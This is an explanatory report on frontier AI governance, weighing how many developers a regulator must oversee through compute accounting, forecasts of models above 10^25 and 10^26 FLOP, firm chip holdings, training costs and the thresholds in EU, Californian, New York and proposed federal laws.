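# How Many and Which Firms a Regulator Must Oversee to Govern Frontier AI

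## The case for overseeing a few large developers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The best-known ones power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Governments worry about them because the same abilities could help someone attack a network or make a biological weapon, and because people may fail to control a sufficiently capable system. Many proposals for governing these models start from the observation that very few firms can train one, so a regulator could watch those firms closely and leave most other makers and users of AI alone.

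### How firms build a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run that data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while a training program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. In post-training, which takes less computing and more human labour, developers reward good answers, penalise bad ones and test the results. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful requests, release the product and continue to update it. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

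*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the narrow supply chain that brings the chips to developers, using market shares from 2020 to 2023. Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips produced by contract factories, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. Data-centre owners install the finished chips by the thousand, and cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google outside China, rent them out. Some developers, including Google and Meta, owned their chips, while others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, had partnered with a cloud company.

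The firms at the far end of the chain build on finished models. A company might sell a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model, without training anything itself. These firms far outnumber the developers, and a short list of supervised companies would leave them out.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

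training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the 6 in the formula in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Passing one token (a word or part of a word) forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four more, for a total of about six. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for these the formula counts only the active parameters.

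For a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the product is 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The same total also equals the number of chips × the seconds they run × their peak speed × the share of that speed they achieve. An Nvidia H100 peaks at nearly 10^15 operations a second, and training runs typically achieve 20% to 60% of the peak. At 40%, training the example model would take about 35,000 H100s running for 100 days. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a firm has can therefore estimate how large a model it could train.

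Neither method is exact. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the rule of thumb and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. Deciding which computing to count is a bigger problem. The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models (2025) include computing used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards, but exclude failed experiments and safety tests. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure.

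That margin matters because laws attach duties to compute thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. With a 30% margin either way, the example model's compute could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above or below the higher threshold.

### What a regulator does, and what it needs to know

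A regulator of frontier AI could take on three tasks. Registration requires firms to tell the regulator who they are and what they operate. Licensing requires them to get permission before they train or release a model. Compliance monitoring means checking continually that a firm follows the law or its own published commitments.

Oversight depends on identifiability and observability. Identifiability is how reliably a regulator can tell which organisations fall under a rule. Observability is how much it can learn about what an identified organisation is doing, with or without that organisation's help. Sastry and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they write that policymakers must be able to identify the actors who develop advanced AI and measure the systems themselves.

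A firm can be identifiable without being observable. OpenAI is well known to train frontier models, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes limited knowledge among policymakers of how developers build, safeguard and test most of the advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. A register mainly needs identifiability. Compliance monitoring also needs observability, and so does licensing, because an official who grants permission for a training run has to find out what the run involves and whether the firm has started without permission. A short list of firms is easier to complete than a long one, but it doesn't reveal what goes on inside them.

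### The argument in four premises

The case for a short list comes down to four claims:

1. The gravest risks appear first in the models that take the most compute to train.
2. Few organisations can assemble that much compute.
3. A regulator can find those organisations and their compute.
4. Close supervision of a few firms costs less and works better than light supervision of many.

Most of the reasoning comes from three works, though none sets it out in this form. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argue from risk. They propose safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce the standards, with licences only for the most dangerous activities. Sastry and colleagues argue from the physical nature of computing hardware. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, draws on the control of nuclear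 material and relies more than the others on the small number of firms.

### Why risk should follow compute

The argument linking danger to size starts with scaling laws, the finding that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters. Particular skills appear less predictably. Anderljung and colleagues cite modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, which seemed to emerge suddenly as models grew, although other researchers dispute how sudden the jumps were. On this view, nobody can say which dangerous ability the next model will have, but the model trained with the most compute is the most likely to have a new one. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, also predicts that general-purpose frontier systems will often be the first to develop such capabilities. Compute is also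 a practical measure for lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas testing has to wait until there is a model.

The case for overseeing a few large developers assumes that dangerous abilities will appear first in models trained with a lot of compute. A specialised model trained with little compute might have them first. Anderljung and colleagues mention a narrow drug-discovery system that proposed over 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers set it to look for poisons. They leave such systems to more targeted laws.

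Cheap improvements to an existing model would also undermine the premise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains have increasingly come from post-training and from using more compute when a model runs. Training compute includes post-training but not the compute used to run the model. Erben and colleagues, who favour compute thresholds, concede that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

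A dangerous ability may appear first in the largest model and then spread. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. The European Commission does not count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller one's total, so a highly capable model can have a low total. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues observed that other developers commonly matched or beat a newly announced result within one to two years. If that holds for dangerous abilities, close supervision of the largest models mostly gains time, and its value depends heavily on how much.

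### Who can assemble the compute

Belfield argues that frontier AI will require so much money and electricity that only a few companies will be able to develop it. Training GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and GPT-4 in 2023 took about 2 × 10^25, a ten-thousandfold rise. Another rise of that size by 2030 would require tens of millions of H100-equivalents, about 5 gigawatts of power (the demand of a city of a million people) and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Belfield argues that no academic group, open-source project or start-up could raise that much, so international governance can concentrate on "5-10 of the biggest companies in the world" and the developers that partner with them. This number of firms depends on a projection that compute will keep growing as it has in the past.

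Other supporters of the approach have larger numbers in mind. Sastry and colleagues put frontier development at "tens of organizations". Erben and colleagues want thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which may come from fewer firms. The difference between five companies and several dozen matters to an agency deciding how many specialists to hire.

Belfield lists developments that would undermine the argument. If scaling laws began to fail, a huge budget would no longer set the leading developers apart. Difficulty supplying enough electricity to one place could stop training runs from growing beyond other firms' reach. Better algorithms could let developers achieve the same capabilities with a smaller budget, and better distributed training could let groups pool chips across many sites. Anderljung and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which millions of actors rather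 than a handful could afford to create a frontier model. They suggest that a government would then do better to regulate how people use models and to build defences against dangerous uses.

Better algorithms lower the cost of reaching any given level of ability, but the cost of building the most capable models still rises because, as Erben and colleagues point out, developers have tended to put the savings into larger models. It could therefore remain true that only a few developers can assemble the compute for a frontier model, even as more than a few become able to assemble enough for last year's most dangerous ability. The case for overseeing only a few developers depends partly on whether a regulator is trying to contain the frontier or that ability.

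### Finding the firms and their chips

People can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but they cannot copy chips. Sastry and colleagues build their case on this difference. They argue that large concentrations of chips are detectable, that their owners can exclude users, that anyone with access can count the chips, and that few companies make them. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. At the same rate, the 35,000 chips in the worked example would draw about 45 megawatts. A site on that scale needs permits, a power connection and a very large building.

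Belfield also compares the AI supply chain with nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies. This comparison makes the case for overseeing a few developers look slightly stronger than it is. When few companies make chips, a government can more easily count the chips as they leave the factory, but the chips may still have many buyers, and the firm that owns a chip may not be the firm that trains on it.

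This premise can fail in two ways. Identifiability fails if a developer can rent chips through intermediaries, spread its training over many small sites or hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Observability fails if officials can see the building but not what runs inside it. Sastry and colleagues accept that finding a data centre does not show which models run there, because most sites handle a mixture of tasks. Separating those tasks would require reports from the owners, which would reduce customers' privacy. Erben and colleagues divide the problem similarly, into checking the compute a firm declares and detecting the training runs it never declares.

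### A few firms closely, or many lightly

Even if the argument is right about where the risky models, their developers and their chips are, a regulator still needs a reason to concentrate on the developers. One reason is cost. Belfield expects only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, each once or twice a year, and compliance to cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. Firms below the threshold would escape the burden. Concentrating on a few developers would also limit the regulator's own spending, because a proper assessment of one model takes scarce technical staff.

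The other reason is that a developer can change the training data or teach a model to refuse harmful requests, while its customers, *From Turing to Tomorrow* stresses, can do neither. If many applications come to run on a handful of systems, a repair to one system reaches every application that runs on it. Regulators who wait until deployment also lose much of their control. Sastry and colleagues argue that a single copy of a model needs relatively little computing power, so officials cannot hope to find every copy, and that thieves could take a model before its developer releases it.

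Opponents, including the computer scientist Andrew Ng, respond that governments should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. They would be right, and the fourth premise wrong, if most serious harm depended on who uses a model and for what, in ways its developer cannot foresee or prevent. Supervising a hospital's use of a model might then do more good than supervising the company that trained it.

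Close supervision could also be done badly. Because only a few firms are at the frontier, much of the expertise a regulator needs is inside the companies it regulates, and rules that rely on their advice may come to favour their interests. Licences could entrench the firms that hold them, and strict national rules could push development abroad. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft when they wrote, list all these dangers among the limitations of their own proposal.

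## How many developers and models are at the frontier

Counting can test the claim that few organisations can assemble the compute for a frontier model, but the result depends on what one counts. By mid-2025 the research institute Epoch AI, which keeps public databases of AI models, had identified 33 models that it estimated took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They came from 12 developers in four countries. OpenAI trained eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five, which together is more than half.

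The number of frontier models depends on what counts as a separate model. In its forecasts, Epoch treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. But Epoch's list of 33 models has separate entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3, even though Epoch thinks OpenAI probably built them on an existing frontier model. A regulator that counted every released variant would count many more models than Epoch does under either approach.

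### Two forecasts of the number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They start with all the computing that the world devotes to AI and divide it up:

1. Total AI computing grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
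2. Developers spend 40% of the total on training models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.
3. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest get about 90% of the training compute. Models in the next tenfold band down get about 9%, and so on. This pattern held fairly steadily from 2017 to 2023.
4. The largest run takes somewhere between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute.

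A program then fills each size band with randomly chosen models until it has used up the band's compute. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times. The table gives the median cumulative number of models at the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
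| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The number of new models above 10^25 FLOP released each year also grows, from a median of 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. These medians are probably low, because Kumar and Manning used Epoch's database of notable models, which includes only models that are expensive, widely used, highly cited, historically important or record-setting. But their totals also include models released only in China, and Western regulators may have no power over those models.

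Kumar and Manning also ran their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% interval. They had fitted the method to data from those same years, so this result is weaker evidence for the forecast than it looks, though they consider it strong.

A regulator could instead set its threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that a median of 14 to 16 new models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest, with no upward trend to 2028. That stability follows almost directly from their assumptions. Suppose the largest run uses 16% of the year's training compute, and the average run within a factor of ten of it is 40% as large. Runs in that range use 90% of the compute, so there are 0.9 ÷ (0.16 × 0.4), or about 14, of them. Total compute cancels out, so industry growth doesn't change the count, but less concentrated compute would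 raise it. If the largest run used only 5%, the same calculation would give 45 models.

A moving threshold would therefore keep a regulator's workload steady as long as the industry stays about as concentrated as it has been. It would also release models from oversight because another developer had trained a larger one. Kumar and Manning note that whether this is acceptable depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier.

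Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of the run. It then estimates how many notable models there will be each year and how close their training runs will come to the largest in size. Its median estimate is about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

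Epoch's projections range from 61 such models by 2030, if investment levels off and only one or two developers keep up with the largest runs, to 528, if investment booms and spreads across many developers. The two medians for the end of 2026, 24 and about 30, are close, but both are based on the same database, so neither independently confirms the other.

### How the forecasts have done

Forecasts for the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, were close at first. Kumar and Manning's method gives 23 models above it at the end of 2024, and Epoch had counted 24. In mid-2025 Epoch counted 33, about halfway between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025.

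Fewer models than expected are known to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's mid-2025 list had two, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. xAI's Grok 4 followed at about 5 × 10^26. The forum comment *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* puts the biggest flagship models of late 2025 at roughly 10 to 25 times the compute of GPT-4, or 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* identifies the largest flagships at that time as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Adding those two makes five models by the end of 2025, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval of 3 to 11 but only half of Epoch's projection.

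Part of the shortfall may be real. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025 to general disappointment. An Epoch analyst told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. After that, developers had less reason to make every new model bigger. The number of notable models of all sizes also fell, from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch's median projection had assumed growth of 18% a year. Late additions to the database could still reverse the fall in 2025.

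The rest of the shortfall may be due only to missing information. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, although it estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Either that growth has slowed or there have been larger runs whose size nobody outside the company knows. The *AI Index* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models.

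This makes a count for 2026 very uncertain. Between December 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, each of which set a record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. They could add four models to the total above 10^26 FLOP if each came from its own pre-training run, but at most one if they all share a run. The true number at the end of 2026 could be close to the forecasts or far below them. The direction is clearer at the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months.

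### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch labels only nine of its 33 compute estimates "high-precision", and none of those is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Where a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch often estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch also lists 22 models that it believes fall below 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot rule out that they exceed it.

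Because compute estimates are this uncertain, lists of which developers and models have passed the thresholds contradict each other. *Claude Opus 4* probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so it could fall on either side of the higher threshold, 10^26. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on California's frontier AI law, names OpenAI and xAI as the only developers publicly known to have passed 10^26, but Epoch puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. *What is California's AI safety law?*, from the think tank Brookings, states that no model has passed 10^26, which is hard to reconcile with Grok-3's training compute.

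These disagreements about which models crossed a threshold matter less for identifying the firms, because OpenAI would be on any list of frontier developers however much compute GPT-4.5 took to train.

### The developers

The table shows which developers have passed each level, according to the estimates above. Alibaba is not on Epoch's list of 33, but Qwen-2.5 72B was only about a fifth short of 10^25 in 2024, so Alibaba's later flagship models have very probably passed that level.

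| Country | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | xAI; probably Anthropic and Google; OpenAI disputed |
| China | ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu; very probably Alibaba | None on Epoch's list |
| France | Mistral | None on Epoch's list |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | None on Epoch's list |

A firm that once passed 10^25 FLOP is not necessarily a frontier developer today. Inflection passed that level in 2023 with a model that used about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. If the threshold were one-tenth of Grok 4's compute, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP, six models on Epoch's mid-2025 list would meet it based on their estimated compute. They come from five firms: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Another eight models on the list have no numerical estimate, but all were made by OpenAI or Google, so including them would not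 add a firm.

The same five firms have the most computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each was using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users. The last column shows the median divided by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch's central estimate of all AI chips then in operation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval | Share of world total |
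|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

These too are estimates. OpenAI has disclosed its total electrical capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch converts that into a number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a leaked memo for Anthropic's figure, in which OpenAI guessed Anthropic's capacity. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain because outsiders can't see how each company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the rest of its business. Epoch has so far covered only American developers, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) states that these five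 probably had the most computing power in the world.

Together the five leading firms used about 38% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a lower figure of 12 million chips in operation if installation takes longer, which would raise the share to about half. Advertising systems, cloud customers, smaller language-model companies and other kinds of AI use the rest. So the chips for another large training run exist outside the five firms, if someone can pay for them.

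Counting corporate groups also gives five, but three of the developers are then part of much larger companies: Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The groups also do business with each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. A regulator that also wanted to deal with the biggest owners of chips would have to add Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, for a total of eight groups.

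### One country, two or several

The number of countries at the frontier depends on the measure. The United States is the only one by capability: according to Epoch AI, every model to lead its index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Poleg uses Epoch's data in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* to show that the United States and China account for nearly all training compute. The *AI Index* counts notable models released in 2025 from more places, with 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

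A list of frontier developers could grow fastest in China. The newsletter article *The Dark Pool* counts nine Chinese companies that released frontier or near-frontier models in April 2026. The Information reported that in July the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and topped a coding leaderboard ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The parameter count alone doesn't show how much compute Kimi K3 took to train.

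Chinese developers have far less money for computing than leading American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A list of frontier developers based on compute might therefore leave out Moonshot, another Chinese developer, while a list based on test results would include it.

### What a large training run costs

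An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 32,000 chips, which is 0.2% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million and need about 3,200 chips for 90 days.

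The price of renting AI chips fell and then rose. Epoch puts H100 rentals at about $3 an hour in 2023 and in the low $2s during 2024. In 2026, rental prices rose about 30% as OpenAI and Anthropic bought all the capacity they could get.

| Price assumption | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $3 an hour (2023) | $21 million | $208 million |
| H100 at $2 an hour | $14 million | $139 million |
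| H100 at $2.60 an hour (after the 2026 rise) | $18 million | $181 million |
| $2 baseline after two years of 49% annual gains | $6 million | $63 million |

The last row reflects better chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which cuts the hardware cost of a fixed amount of training by a third each year. Nvidia's newer GB200 does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a 10^26 run needs about 27 million GB200-hours, or 12,700 chips for 90 days. At 2026 prices, the GB200 is cheaper than the H100 for this run if it rents for less than about $6.60 an hour.

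As the price of compute falls, the number of firms that can afford to train a model above a fixed threshold tends to grow, though a chip shortage can interrupt the fall for a year, as it did in 2026. A 10^25 FLOP training run costs $14 million, which many large companies that few people think of as AI developers can already afford. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, has trained a model with that much compute.

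These figures are a minimum. Denain and Wu point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that developers use most of their research computing on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A newcomer also has to hire people who know how to run tens of thousands of chips together. However, a firm can avoid some of the experimentation by copying methods others have already found.

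The cost of staying at the frontier, however, is rising. By the same method, training Grok 4, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would cost about $700 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, finds that the most expensive training run now costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. Epoch estimates that frontier training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, because developers increase compute faster than chips get cheaper. This is consistent with Belfield's prediction that only a few companies will be able to keep up.

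### Why models multiply faster than firms

A firm that has acquired the computing power to train one frontier model can use it again to train the next. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, all the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours. OpenAI would not devote all of it to one run, because it also has to serve users and do experiments, but it could fit many runs of that size into a year.

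Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $110 million a day, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A 10^26 FLOP training run costing $140 million would therefore take little more than a day of Anthropic's spending, while a new entrant would have to raise the whole sum before it had a product to sell.

Competition gives the leading firms a reason to use this capacity often. From November 2025 to June 2026, six models in succession set the record on Epoch's capabilities index: four from OpenAI, one from Google and one from Anthropic. A regulator that inspected firms would have had three to visit in that period, while one that assessed each new record-setting model before release would have had to finish six assessments, including four for OpenAI in less than five months.

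## Which firms the legal thresholds cover

Legislators define the kind of model or firm a law covers rather than naming the five leading developers, because a list would miss any new ones. Each company works out for itself whether it fits the definition. In the EU, a company that trains a model above the compute threshold must notify the European Commission on its own initiative.

Companies need to be able to tell early, and without much argument, whether a legal definition covers them. California's legislature wrote both aims into SB 53, the frontier AI law it passed in 2025. The review criteria in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* favour definitions that let a developer determine easily, before it trains or deploys a model, whether the law applies. A definition that meets both aims can still cover the wrong firms.

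### The tests in current laws and bills

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. As the think tank Center for Data Innovation points out, the Act defines the capabilities that qualify a model by comparison with the most advanced models rather than by a fixed figure. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model belongs in this class. The provider can argue that it does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

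California and New York set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP and reserve the heavier duties for firms with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that this includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its parent. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while considering the bill, which exempted any developer with revenue between those figures from the heavier duties.

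The main federal bill is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers and sets its dollar thresholds as totals over the previous 36 months, so the yearly amounts are lower than the stated figures. The middle tier starts at an average of about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in AI development spending.

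California may soon have a second test. State senator Josh Becker unveiled SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). The bill would limit the share of computing that the biggest developers devote to AI research. It would apply to firms that pass both a compute test and a spending test (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*).

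| Law or bill | Test of the model | Test of the firm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable presumption), or designation by the Commission | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, with affiliates | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Enacted |
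| H.R. 9925 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in 36 months, with affiliates. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | In committee |
| California SB 27 | Above 10^25 FLOP | Over $1 billion in frontier AI research and development in 12 months | Introduced |

Illinois has a closely related law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups it with the California and New York laws whose subject matter the federal bill would take over. Unlike the three state laws, a June 2026 federal discussion draft included a revenue threshold for frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. H.R. 9925, which grew out of that draft, has no revenue threshold for its lowest tier.

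### What each test measures

Training compute is the most common test because a developer can calculate it in advance. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, adds that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

But compute and capability can come apart. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives eight examples of frontier models from March 2025. The rule of thumb for training compute puts three of them below even the EU's threshold of 10^25:

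- Alibaba's QwQ-32B, at about 3.5 × 10^24
- DeepSeek's R1, at about 3.3 × 10^24 before its final reinforcement learning
- Meta's Llama 3.3, at about 6.3 × 10^24

Only one of the eight models, xAI's Grok-3, has a well-known estimate of training compute above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The experts who advised California's governor therefore listed many more frontier models than would meet the state's threshold.

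*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes the same point with OpenAI's o1-mini. OpenAI released this small model in September 2024, about two weeks before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The model almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering.

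Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect training compute to become harder to define. Post-training once took about 1% of the total, and perhaps 10% to 20% by mid-2025. If a model keeps learning after release, some of the computing that serves customers is also training. If a covered model designs a more efficient successor, legislators must decide whether the successor inherits its status. The European Commission has settled some accounting questions, such as how to count synthetic data and failed experiments, but an American state could settle them differently. The same model might then exceed the threshold in one state but not another, and a developer could choose an accounting method that keeps its model just below the threshold.

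To be covered by SB 1047, a model also had to cost at least $100 million to train. Legislators added this test after critics objected that cheaper computing would bring ever more models above 10^26 FLOP. At $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, it will buy about 1.6 × 10^26 in two years. A cost threshold therefore rises in FLOP as chips improve, and it stops covering models that have become cheap to train. Whether this is an advantage depends on the danger, since a model that could help someone make a weapon is still dangerous when chips get cheaper.

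A capability test would come closest to measuring what worries governments. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on risk-relevant capabilities and revise it over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Such properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Worse, the test would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would subject them to heavy regulation.

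The number of users measures how far the effects of a failure would spread. The AI Act lists it as one factor in designating models, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats thresholds as imperfect but necessary and recommends that each fit the purpose of the duty attached to it. By that reasoning, the number of users suits a duty to report harm after release, but not a duty to test a model before release, when it has no users.

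Revenue is the simplest test to apply. A company knows last year's figure before it plans this year's training, and its auditors can confirm it. But revenue measures whether a company can afford regulation, not how dangerous its models are. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists other signs of a firm's size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 employees working on AI. The valuation and fundraising tests would cover a company that has investors but no customers.

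Letting an official designate models can correct the errors of any numerical test, provided the official already knows about the model. But it gives developers less warning. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration has regularly prevented releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. The EU limits this problem by listing what the Commission must consider when it designates a model.

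### Testing the model or testing the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose choosing which firms to regulate, rather than which models, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

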